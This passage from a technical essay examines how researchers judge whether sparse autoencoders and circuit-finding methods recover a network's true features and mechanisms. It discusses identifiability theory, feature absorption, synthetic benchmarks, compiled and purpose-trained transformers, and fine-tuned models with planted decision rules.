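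The guarantee covers more active features in higher dimensions. Random directions in $d$ dimensions have a spark of $d+1$, so the limit is 1,152 active features for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on it used at most 320. No known method computes the spark of a large dictionary efficiently, so researchers often use a cruder condition, $k<(1+1/\mu)/2$, where $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. This condition can cover far fewer active features than the spark condition. For 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, as in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, $\mu$ is about 0.5, so it covers one active feature and the spark condition covers 50. The data has about 20 active features.

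An SAE must also learn the directions, which requires further conditions. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, proved that a spark condition is enough if the data also varies in two ways. First, the relative strengths of features that occur together must vary. Second, each feature must be the only one shared by all the sets of co-occurring features that contain it. Given enough samples, every dictionary of the right size that reconstructs the data with at most $k$ active features per sample is then the original one, up to the order and scale of its columns, which don't affect recall. With noisy data, the error in the recovered directions grows in proportion to the noise.

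Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, had concluded from an earlier theorem of this kind that, under its conditions, any sparse method that reconstructs the data has found the original dictionary. In that case, checking the dictionary would not require a reference.

Real SAEs are some way from this situation. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes a result that guarantees unique features for an SAE with a fixed number of active latents, but only if its reconstruction error is zero. Korznikov and colleagues' ordinary SAE had an explained variance of 0.85. The amount of data is another worry. One version of Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem asks for

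$$N=m(k-1)\binom{m}{k}+m$$

samples for $m$ features, which comes to more than $10^{56}$ for 3,200 features with 20 active. (This number is sufficient, and probably far more than necessary: in their simulations of small problems, a small fraction of it was nearly always enough.)

Even a unique answer may be hard to find. In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) gave an efficient algorithm and proved that it probably recovers the dictionary, but only when the dictionary has as many features as dimensions, which rules out superposition. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013) extended such guarantees to larger dictionaries whose directions overlap little. These guarantees usually require a strict limit on how many features are active together. In *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries*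 (2013), the limit for approximate recovery grows with the fourth root of the number of dimensions or of features, whichever is smaller. For Gemma-2-2B, that would be about seven active features if the unstated constant were 1.

Recovery may well succeed beyond these limits, which describe what researchers can prove. *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2014) shows that a training objective can have a local optimum close to the true dictionary even when too many features are active for the spark condition. But that helps only if training starts close enough to the true dictionary to reach that optimum.

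### A sparser dictionary than the reference

The requirement that features occur in varied combinations fails whenever one feature implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". Suppose "animal" is present on 100 tokens and "dog" on 30 of them. Each feature has strength 1 when present, and their directions are perpendicular. The reference dictionary has one latent for each feature. A second dictionary keeps the "animal" latent but replaces the "dog" latent with one whose direction is the sum of the two features' directions.

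| Active latents | Reference dictionary | Merged dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| On the 70 tokens with only "animal" | 70 × 1 | 70 × 1 |
| On the 30 tokens with both features | 30 × 2 | 30 × 1 |
| Total | 130 | 100 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every token exactly, but the merged one is sparser, so a method that minimizes the number of active latents will select it. The standard penalty on the sum of activations is also lower for the merged dictionary. If all directions have length 1, the merged latent needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ to represent both features, so the activations sum to $70+30\sqrt{2}\approx112$ for the merged dictionary and 130 for the reference.

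The "animal" latent of the merged dictionary fires on 70 tokens, all containing "animal", so its firing-level precision is 1.0. Its recall is 0.7. The merged latent fires on exactly the tokens with "dog", so its firing-level scores for that feature are perfect, but its cosine similarity to the "dog" direction is only 0.71. At a threshold of 0.9, component-level recall is therefore 1/2.

More data or a better optimizer wouldn't improve these scores, because the SAE already achieves a better value of its objective than the reference does. Researchers call this pattern absorption and have measured it in language models too. The spark condition doesn't prevent it, because two perpendicular directions easily satisfy that condition. Absorption occurs here because every set of features that contains "dog" also contains "animal".

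The example assumes that the two features always occur in the same proportion. If "animal" has strength 2 on some token and "dog" has strength 1, the merged latent accounts for one unit of each, and the "animal" latent has to supply the remaining unit. Two latents then fire, as in the reference dictionary. If this happens on all 30 tokens, the two dictionaries tie at 130, so the count favours neither.

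The standard penalty is still lower for the merged dictionary, because the activations on such a token sum to $1+\sqrt{2}\approx2.41$ there and to 3 in the reference dictionary. The "animal" latent now fires on all 100 tokens, so its recall is 1.0, and only a comparison of directions would show that the other latent is wrong.

Whether the merged dictionary is wrong is debatable. Later layers receive the same vectors under both dictionaries, so what they compute cannot depend on which one the researcher prefers. However, intervening on a latent can have different effects under the two dictionaries. In the original example, switching off the "animal" latent removes "animal" from all 100 tokens in the reference dictionary but from only 70 in the merged one.

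### Whether causal tests can decide

Since interventions distinguish the two dictionaries, they might also show which decomposition a network uses. Causal abstraction formalizes this idea. A network implements an algorithm if intervening on the network's states has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the algorithm's variables. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how often the effects match.

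The test depends on what counts as "corresponding". Researchers usually apply a linear map to the activations first, in effect rotating the axes, so that a variable can lie along any direction rather than only in particular neurons. They swap values in the new coordinates and then map back. But the definition doesn't require the map to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if any invertible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, so the test can't show which algorithm the network uses.

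The proof assumes that the set of inputs is countable, that every layer keeps all inputs distinguishable and can lead to every output, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables. Each input then has its own hidden state, so the map can work like a lookup table that sends each state to the value the algorithm requires. Because the map itself carries out the algorithm, the fit provides little information about the network.

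Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice with Pythia, a family of small language models, on the task of completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the two names appear. With non-linear maps, IIA reached 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

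When the training and test sentences shared no names, though, IIA was low. The maps had apparently learned facts about particular names, so testing on new names is a useful safeguard. Linear maps also gave more sensible results. For the largest Pythia model in the study, their IIA came close to perfect only after training, and it rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did. Sutter and colleagues said that this inclined them towards linear maps, but that they couldn't formally justify the choice.

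The justification would have to come from evidence about how networks store information, and that evidence is disputed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model was known to store a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do so. Sutter and colleagues see strong evidence that some concepts are stored non-linearly. The disagreement is partly about what "linear" means. Both papers cite work by Engels and colleagues on features that need several dimensions. Sutter and colleagues count these features as evidence against linear encoding, while the other paper describes them as linear but multi-dimensional.

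Even a strict limit on the map wouldn't guarantee a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues found their 159 mappings by assigning variables directly to groups of neurons, without a learned map.

### What recall measures if the answer isn't unique

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the search for a "One True Decomposition" is misguided. Its example is from biology, where a neuron's firing can be a basic component in one explanation and the product of a mechanism of ion channels in another. Neither level is more real, and which one matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. The paper applies the same reasoning to SAEs whose features split into finer ones as the dictionary grows, which looks like a defect only if one assumes a single correct granularity. It says researchers should judge decompositions by how well they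 support causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

The argument from levels works well for a latent that splits "dog" into large and small dogs, but less well for the XOR networks, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations at the same level. The pragmatic part still applies there. Someone who only wants to predict and control the network can use any explanation that allows this, much as physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different entities but give the same predictions.

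Others hope to find the mechanisms that training produced. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced VPD, a parameter decomposition method. It looks for simple components, of which only a few are needed on any input and the rest can be switched off in any combination without changing the output. Bushnaq and colleagues call components with all these properties strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms. They concede in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist in non-toy networks.

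Their standard is much stricter than the one in the XOR experiments, where a circuit only had to work with everything else removed. A circuit that works in that condition would fail their standard if it stopped working when some of the other components were switched back on. The standard may still not settle every choice, because if two components are perfectly interchangeable, a researcher can call either one necessary and switch off the other.

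If a network has a single set of mechanisms, and the reference lists them, recall is the share of them that a method found. A missing component is then an error, whatever the researcher's purpose. For someone who shares Williams and colleagues' view, recall measures agreement with a decomposition that suits a particular purpose, so whether a given recall is good depends on the researcher's own purpose. A recall of 0.7 for the "animal" latent is a serious failure if the latent is meant to flag every mention of an animal. The same recall doesn't matter if the aim is to describe the activations with as few latents as possible, because the merged dictionary does that better.

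When several explanations pass the same tests, researchers could also score a method against each of them and keep the best result. But with tens of thousands of valid explanations, as in the XOR networks, almost any output might come close to one. A stricter option is to count only what the valid explanations share. In the XOR network that Méloux and colleagues listed in detail, the algorithm-first search found 12 perfect mappings. All of them assign $A\land B$ or its negation to the same neuron, while $A\lor B$ or its negation can go to either of two others. A method that missed the first neuron would be wrong under all 12 mappings. If it chose the other of the two possible neurons for $A\lor B$, it would disagree with the reference but still fit other valid mappings.

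## Experiments with synthetic activations whose features are known

A researcher who generates activations from a chosen set of features knows which decomposition is the true one, even if others would fit the data equally well. The researcher first draws a direction $f_i$ for each feature, usually at random. For each sample, they decide which features are present ($b_i=1$) and which are absent ($b_i=0$), draw a strength $c_i$ for each feature that is present, and add everything up:

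$$x=\sum_i b_i\,c_i\,f_i$$

The researcher then trains an SAE on the sums alone, and compares its decoder directions with the $f_i$ or checks whether its latents fire when $b_i$ is 1.

An early version of this experiment is in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which Lee Sharkey and two colleagues published in 2022. They generated twice as many features as dimensions, made some features much more common than others, and let some of them tend to occur together. A standard SAE recovered almost all the features, which slightly surprised them. The sparsity penalty had to fall within a range spanning almost a factor of ten. With a weaker penalty, the SAE could still reconstruct the data well but recovered the features poorly. Dictionary size mattered less, and dictionaries with up to eight times as many latents as features still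 worked.

Their SAEs behaved quite differently on a small language model than on the toy data. In early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge returned to this discrepancy in *Minor sparse coding update* and found that the results from an even smaller language model resembled the toy results more closely.

### Good reconstruction, few features

Korznikov and colleagues considered such tests too easy, because SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension. Their synthetic data therefore has 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present in each sample. In one version, all features are equally common. In the other, the most common feature occurs in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the number of features in the data and the number present in a typical sample.

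The researchers compared four SAE designs, which enforce sparsity differently. TopK keeps a fixed number of the highest activations for each sample. BatchTopK keeps the highest activations across a batch, so one sample can use more latents than another. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets activations below it to zero. A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct the data from only the first part of its list of latents, which encourages general features to appear there.

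| SAE design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three unsuccessful designs had an explained variance of about 0.67. With varied frequencies, all four designs had an explained variance of 0.71, although TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others. Someone who looked only at sparsity and reconstruction could not have identified the better dictionary.

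In the varied data, the SAEs recovered almost only common features. Recall counts each feature once, so it doesn't reflect how often the missed features occur. Given how Korznikov and colleagues drew the frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. If each SAE recovered exactly the most common features, the ones TopK missed hardly ever appear, while the other designs failed much more seriously, missing features that account for nearly half of all occurrences.

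### Whether the task was fair

The SAEs had the right number of latents and the right L0, and the features occurred independently, so no feature implied another. These conditions made the task easier, but 20 active features are a lot for 100 dimensions.

To see why, suppose an SAE already has all 3,200 correct directions. Its encoder detects each feature by taking one weighted sum of the activation vector. A feature present with strength 1 contributes 1 to its own sum. The other active features add noise to each sum, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20/100}$, or 0.45, because their directions overlap slightly with the direction of the feature being detected. More than 3,000 features are absent, so dozens of their sums will exceed 1 by chance. By a rough calculation, only about seven of the 20 highest sums would belong to features that are present.

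The correct sparse solution is still unique here, because the spark condition covers up to 50 active features. But finding it takes more than one weighted sum per feature, so even a perfect dictionary with an ordinary encoder would have a firing-level precision and recall of only about a third. Korznikov and colleagues scored only directions, so TopK's 99.9% doesn't mean that its latents fired at the right times.

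TopK's result shows that the equal-frequency data contained enough information for an SAE to learn the directions, and that one could. The three failures must have something to do with the designs or their training. BatchTopK's failure is especially odd, since it differs from TopK only in sharing its budget across samples. If anything, that should suit this data, in which the number of active features varies from sample to sample. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit leaves training less room to find alternative representations. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

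### Random baselines on a real model

Korznikov and colleagues couldn't score SAEs for Gemma-2-2B this way, because nobody knows its features. Instead, they asked whether SAEs with random parts would do worse on the usual tests. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder still learns when each latent should fire. A frozen encoder keeps its random directions while the decoder learns, though the threshold for firing can still change. The soft-frozen decoder, described earlier, can learn, but its directions must stay near their random starting values.

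Besides reconstruction and automated interpretability, the evaluation included sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews and measures how accurately it classifies texts, where guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing replaces some latent values for "Paris" with values for "Tokyo", so that the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others.

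The headline comparisons look bad for trained SAEs. The random baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. However, the probing and editing figures come from different baselines. These are the averages over three runs for BatchTopK:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
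| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches the trained SAE in every column. The frozen decoder comes close on single-latent probing but does much worse on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the opposite. The researchers drew the frozen decoder's directions from a distribution with the same covariance as Gemma's activations, which gave better results than drawing them uniformly. Across two SAE designs and three model layers, the trained SAE was significantly better than the frozen versions on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on single-latent probing in 21 of 30, and on editing in 20 of 30.

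The small gaps may also reflect the tests more than the SAEs. An edit that changes nothing never changes the chosen fact and always preserves the others, so it should get an editing score of about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE had an explained variance of zero and probed exactly at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. Because the editing test barely separates the trained SAE from a useless one, it can't show that the trained SAE is useless.

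Chanin found a related problem when he audited SAEBench, a standard collection of SAE tests that includes both sparse probing and this editing test. He ran the tests five times on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Scores from two single runs of the one-latent probing test had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, and the main gap is only 0.03. Averaging over three runs helps, but the trained SAE's scores still had a standard deviation of 0.026. On a newer probing test with 113 datasets instead of five, a difference of at least 0.004 was reliable, so repeating the comparison with that test would be informative.

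Other evidence supports the doubts about interpretability scores. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that SAE latents were about as interpretable for transformers with random weights as for trained ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high scores for GPT-2 with random weights, but the features didn't reappear when training started from a different random seed. Repeating the training can thus reveal a problem that doesn't show up in the interpretability score.

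Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs, which seems right. But because frozen TopK SAEs were also competitive on Gemma, they conclude that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artifact of the simple setting. That doesn't follow. If these tests can't detect whether an SAE has found a model's features, a TopK SAE that had found all of them might get the same scores.

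### Adding correlation and hierarchy

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to make the data more realistic. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be present only if its parent is, as with "dog" and "animal", and features with the same parent exclude each other. Weak random correlations add further dependencies. Some features are far more common than others, and an average of 34 are present at once.

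The strength of a child feature also scales with its parent's, so the ratio between the two varies little. This makes absorption more likely.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples. They varied L0 from 15 to 45, with five runs at each value. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and firing-level F1, despite poor reconstruction. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs were close on all three measures. The best F1 was about 0.88, well below the 0.974 that ordinary classifiers achieved when trained on labelled examples of each feature. Like the SAEs' encoders, those classifiers take one weighted sum per feature. So on this data a simple encoder could do considerably better than the SAEs did, which was not the case on the more crowded data of Korznikov and colleagues.

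Raising L0 improved firing-level recall but lowered precision. When L0 is low, a latent presumably fires only when its reading is very high, so it misses weaker occurrences of its feature. With a higher L0, latents catch more of these occurrences but also fire when their readings are high only because of interference. An SAE can therefore score better or worse on either measure without learning different directions. F1 penalizes both missed and false firings, but no L0 in this range brought any design close to a perfect score.

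Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. Their encoder finds the latent that best matches the activation vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. In principle, this should help with crowded data, because removing one feature also removes its interference with the others. But the remainder also contains errors from earlier choices, and a later latent can reduce these errors without representing any feature that is present.

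To test whether this was happening, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the number of dimensions from 768 to values between 256 and 1,536. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features. As overlap increased, the explained variance of the other SAEs fell, as expected. Matching Pursuit's explained variance rose, while its MCC and F1 fell. The encoder was apparently using accidental overlaps to improve the reconstruction. A researcher who selected an SAE by its reconstruction error would have chosen Matching Pursuit, and the case for it would have looked stronger as overlap increased, even though its features got worse.

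### Why the two experiments give different pictures

SynthSAEBench adds dependencies between features, yet its SAEs appear to do much better than most of those that Korznikov and colleagues trained. Part of the reason is that its data is less crowded:

| | Korznikov and colleagues | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 3,200 in 100 | 16,384 in 768 |
| Average similarity of a feature to its nearest neighbour | about 0.36 | about 0.15 |
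| Noise in the reading of one feature of strength 1 | about 0.45 | about 0.21 |
| Rarest features | one sample in 316,000 | one sample in 2,000 |
| Latents | 3,200 | 4,096 |

The scores also have different denominators. Every rare feature an SAE misses lowers the recall that Korznikov and colleagues report, while most missed features don't affect Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's averages, so an F1 of 0.88 isn't directly comparable to a recall of 8%. Component-level recall can't exceed 25% for SAEs the size of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's, so none of theirs could match TopK's 43% in the other experiment.

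These differences don't explain everything, because Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench and got a different ranking. TopK had the highest mean max cosine similarity, 0.64 at an L0 of 20 and 0.83 at an L0 of 100. Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest, 0.31 and 0.38 at the same L0s. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had ranked Matryoshka first, but they hadn't tested plain TopK.

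Training details may account for some of the disagreement over Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many latents in Matryoshka SAEs almost never fired at low L0, and they changed an auxiliary part of the training objective to reduce the problem. The two teams probably didn't use the same dictionary size or average either. With 4,096 latents, the best possible average similarity over all 16,384 features is about 0.5, which a dictionary could reach if each latent merged four perpendicular features. TopK's 0.83 must therefore come from a larger dictionary or from averaging over something else. Until someone runs all the designs with the same settings and scores, claims that Matryoshka or TopK recovers features best apply only to particular training procedures.

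### Whether a recovered feature does anything

The features in Bal's July 2026 audit come from a toy network of the kind that Elhage and colleagues introduced, so the network learned their directions during training. It compresses 32 features into eight numbers. Each feature is present in 5% of samples, and errors on more important features count for more. The network dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the eight numbers and scored them against the directions of those 22 features in the network's weights.

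At an L0 (number of active latents) of about 4, TopK recovered all 22 features in each of three runs, and a standard SAE with an L1 penalty recovered an average of 77%. As TopK's L0 rose from 4 to 13, its reconstruction error fell from 0.0106 to 0.0003, but its recovery score also fell, from 1.00 to 0.11, no better than random directions. This is unsurprising in eight dimensions, where eight independent directions can reproduce any point. Reconstruction therefore does little to push an SAE with 13 active latents toward the true features, especially when a sample contains fewer than two of them on average.

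Bal also looked at why the L1 penalty did worse. He kept each SAE's choice of active latents fixed and adjusted only their strengths to reduce the error. For the L1 SAE, this removed 91% of the error and raised the strengths by an average of 22.5%, so the penalty had evidently been pushing them below their best values. For the TopK SAE, it removed 65% of the error but hardly changed the average strength.

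The causal test measures whether a matched latent affects the feature it supposedly represents. Bal presented one feature at a time, switched off its matched latent, and measured how far the network's output for that feature fell relative to the average change in the other outputs. For the good TopK SAE, the median ratio was about 169, so the typical latent had a strong and specific effect. For the SAE with an L0 of 13, the median was zero because in 17 of its 22 pairs the latent never fired when the feature was present, so switching it off changed nothing.

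These 17 are 77% of all matched pairs, and only one of them passed the recovery threshold of 0.9. Bal mistakenly writes in his abstract that they are up to 77% of the features that pass. When he retrained both SAEs with a fully deterministic procedure, 18 features of the poor SAE passed, and three of those 18 had latents that never fired. That rate of 17% is the more relevant figure. The poor SAE's recovery score is also unstable, since it rose from 0.11 to 0.82 (18 of 22) when he retrained with the same nominal settings.

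The good SAE's failures have a clearer cause. Two of its latents never fired for a feature they matched almost perfectly. In both cases, the network had stored that feature and another in opposite directions, and the latent could fire only for the other one because its activation can't be negative. In several such pairs, forcing the latent to a negative value still changed the right output, so a researcher could use it to steer a feature it would never detect.

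### From synthetic data to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower-bound test. They argue that a design that fails when every feature is a direction by construction is unlikely to work on a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that making their own data more realistic would only make the task harder.

Both arguments assume that the synthetic task is easier than the real one in every way that matters. It is easier in that every synthetic feature is a single direction, while some real features may not be. But the experimenter also chooses how many features there are, how often they occur, and how much they overlap, and these choices could easily make the task harder than the real one. Gemma-2-2B would need about 460 features active at once in its 2,304 dimensions to be as crowded as the data of Korznikov and colleagues, and nobody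 knows whether it has that many. A trained network might also give nearly perpendicular directions to features that often occur together, which a random generator doesn't do.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to choose a realistic amount of overlap. They estimate that nearest neighbours in their data are about as similar as they would be if Gemma-2-2B had a billion features. They also point out that SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns from language models, including Matryoshka's good scores despite poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit's poor scores despite good reconstruction, and the advantage of supervised classifiers. This is evidence that the synthetic data resemble language model activations, but researchers already knew these patterns when the benchmark was built. Korznikov and colleagues also obtained a different ranking on the same data, which weakens the evidence from the Matryoshka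 pattern. A prediction about a new design, made on synthetic data before anyone tested the design on a language model, would be more convincing.

There is also a risk of circular reasoning, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use agreement with SAEBench to argue that their data is realistic, and Chanin's later audit uses that data to decide which SAEBench tests are reliable. The audit has some independent support, however, because a problem it found on synthetic data had a counterpart in a real model. On the synthetic data, one test of whether an SAE can remove a spurious association became negatively correlated with true feature recovery in the setting where the test switched off many latents. In the same setting on Gemma-2-2B, the test's scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. Bal likewise found that one of seven matches in an SAE for GPT-2 small was a latent that never fired, though seven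 matches are too few to show how common the problem is.

Some conclusions don't depend on how closely the synthetic activations resemble real ones. A single clear failure on synthetic data refutes the claim that good reconstruction and sparsity guarantee that an SAE has found the true features, because a guarantee would have to hold there too. The 8% recall, by contrast, depends on the frequencies and overlaps that Korznikov and colleagues chose, so it can't be used to estimate what fraction of Gemma's features an SAE recovers.

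## Experiments on networks whose mechanism is known

Synthetic activations have known features, but no network computes anything with them. To test methods that look for circuits or for parts of the weights, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know. The most direct way to get one is to write its weights by hand or have a compiler write them.

### Compiled networks

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program written in RASP into the weights of a transformer. RASP is a small language whose operations match what transformer layers can do. Operations that work on each token separately, such as checking whether a character is an "x", become MLP layers. Operations that pick out certain tokens and average a value over them become attention heads. Tracr reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable in the program,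 then sets the weights so that each head or layer reads its input variables and writes its result into the right dimensions.

The weights of a compiled network look very different from those of a trained one. Most of them are zero, and each head performs one function. The network also has no superposition, because its variables never share dimensions. A method that relies on these properties could get a perfect score on compiled networks and still fail on trained ones.

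Even the reference circuit of a compiled network can be disputed. One example is the circuit of X-Proportion, a network that Conmy and colleagues used to test ACDC. At each position, X-Proportion outputs the share of the characters so far that are "x". An MLP layer marks which characters are "x", and an attention head averages these marks over the earlier positions. The head gets the marks from the MLP layer. To select the earlier characters, it also uses their positions, which it gets directly from the input.

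*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows that whether the edge from the input to the head belongs to the circuit depends on the type of ablation. Zero ablation removes everything the edge carries, including the positions, so the head can no longer select what to average, and the edge counts as part of the circuit. Resample ablation (activation patching with values from another input) replaces the positions with those from another string. Positions are the same in every string, so nothing changes, and the edge counts as superfluous.

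If we count one edge per pair of connected parts, the circuit has four edges under zero ablation and three under resample ablation. A method that returned those three would have a precision of 1 against either reference, but its recall would be 3/4 against the zero-ablation reference and 1 against the resample-ablation reference.

Conmy and colleagues had used the zero-ablation circuit as their reference, although all three methods they compared used resample ablation or an approximation of it. None of the methods recovered that reference completely. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the resample-ablation circuit instead, all three recovered it perfectly, both in X-Proportion and in a second compiled network that reverses a sequence. (They had also changed two of the methods to rank edges directly. The earlier versions kept every edge between two important nodes, which can make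 a perfect ranking impossible.)

The program shows exactly what the disputed edge carries, and each circuit is correct under some definition of the task. The choice between them depends on whether the task includes working out the positions. Changing the reference until the methods pass can therefore be legitimate, though it may look like cheating.

### The same problem in a trained network

A trained network has no known program to check a decomposition against. Miller and colleagues re-tested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small that predicts who receives an object in sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The circuit's discoverers had reported that it reproduced 87% of the full network's preference for the right name over the wrong one. They measured this by replacing the outputs of all nodes outside the circuit with averages at particular token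 positions.

Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores. Replacing the averages with values from a single other sentence lowered the scores, as did ablating at every token position. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%, which might have led the discoverers to look for a different circuit.

The score also depended on the order of the arithmetic. The circuit's discoverers averaged the preferences over all prompts and then took the ratio. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives substantially higher numbers, because some prompts have very large ratios. If the preference for the right name on some prompt is only 0.01 in the full network but 2 in the circuit, that prompt scores 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found outliers of this size, and also found that the circuit matched the network's behaviour on average but not on many individual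 prompts.

They advise deciding first what the circuit should explain. Zero ablation is appropriate if the circuit should include whatever makes the network predict a name. Mean ablation is appropriate if the researcher takes that for granted and only wants to explain why the network predicts one name over the other.

### Networks trained to contain a chosen circuit

Another option is to train a network to use a particular circuit, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues did for the small transformers in *InterpBench* (2024). They start with an algorithm and assign each of its variables to a part of the network. During training, they replace the value of one part with its value from a run on another input, and penalize the network unless its output changes as the algorithm's does under the same swap. This is the interchange intervention from the section on theory, used here to train the network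 instead of to test an explanation of it.

They also swap values in parts outside the circuit and penalize any effect on the output. Without this second penalty, other parts of the network might perform some of the circuit's computation. A method that correctly found those parts would then score lower on precision.

The resulting weights come from gradient descent, so they are more realistic than compiled ones, though no ordinary language model has been trained this way. The X-Proportion problem can also occur here. Swapping values between inputs tests only information that differs between them, so parts outside the circuit could still supply a constant value the network needs. The reference is therefore best suited to methods that use resample ablation.

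The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published in 2025, includes a network from InterpBench and uses the area under the ROC curve to score how well methods recover its edges. For ordinary language models, which have no known circuit, MIB measures faithfulness across a range of circuit sizes. The best methods for finding circuits either estimated each edge's effect from gradients or learned which edges to keep. In a separate test, where methods had to locate an algorithm's variables, SAE latents did no better than neurons.

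### Planted decision rules

An experimenter can also train a network to follow a chosen rule without specifying which parts should carry it out. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each input had ten fields, such as price, colour and horsepower. Each copy learned its own randomly drawn decision tree, which used one to four of the fields.

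An AI agent then saw a copy's decisions on ten inputs and had to work out the rule. Most agents also got the output of one interpretability tool for those inputs. The researchers compared the fields in the agent's rule with the fields in the tree. These are averages over the copies that had received no training in explaining their decisions:

| Extra information for the agent | Precision | Recall | F1 |
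|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 59.3% | 61.6% |
| SAE latents with descriptions | 69.5% | 62.0% | 63.2% |
| Circuit tracing | 66.4% | 58.8% | 60.2% |
| Gradients | 84.6% | 69.5% | 73.6% |
| Relevance patching | 89.6% | 74.2% | 78.4% |

Gradients measure how much a small change to each field would affect the decision, and relevance patching refines the same idea. Both helped a lot, but the SAE latents made almost no difference.

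An agent can get many fields right from the ten decisions alone, so these scores don't isolate what the tool contributes. Zhong and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, on 80 copies that had learned to make decisions about cars. They checked whether a tool scored each field higher in copies whose tree used that field. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a copy that uses the field gets a higher score than one that doesn't, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance. The average AUC was 0.90 for relevance patching, 0.85 for gradients, and 0.50 to 0.51 for the different SAE-based scores.

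This is a bad result for the SAE-based tools, but it doesn't show that the latents contained no information about the rule. The score for a field came from counting how often the automatically written descriptions of active latents mentioned it. In one version, the descriptions mentioned a field only 0.2 to 0.3 times on average. A latent that tracked the deciding field but had a vague description would have added nothing to that field's score. The SAEs were also older than the fine-tuned copies, so they couldn't have learned directions that appeared during fine-tuning.

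The test also favours gradients, because its reference is a list of inputs and gradients measure the influence of inputs. Pando has no reference for the internal components that SAEs are supposed to find. Still, the result is worrying for anyone who wants to use SAEs to discover what a model bases its decisions on. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI research agent spend about 25 hours on 78 attempts to build a better tool. The agent tried SAE features among many other things, and achieved modest improvements on relevance patching.

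Sometimes no tool was necessary. In copies that had learned to explain their decisions truthfully, an agent that read the start of the explanation reached an F1 of 80.5%, compared with 75.7% for relevance patching. Without this comparison, relevance patching's score would have looked like evidence that the agent needed to look inside the network.

### Splitting the weights

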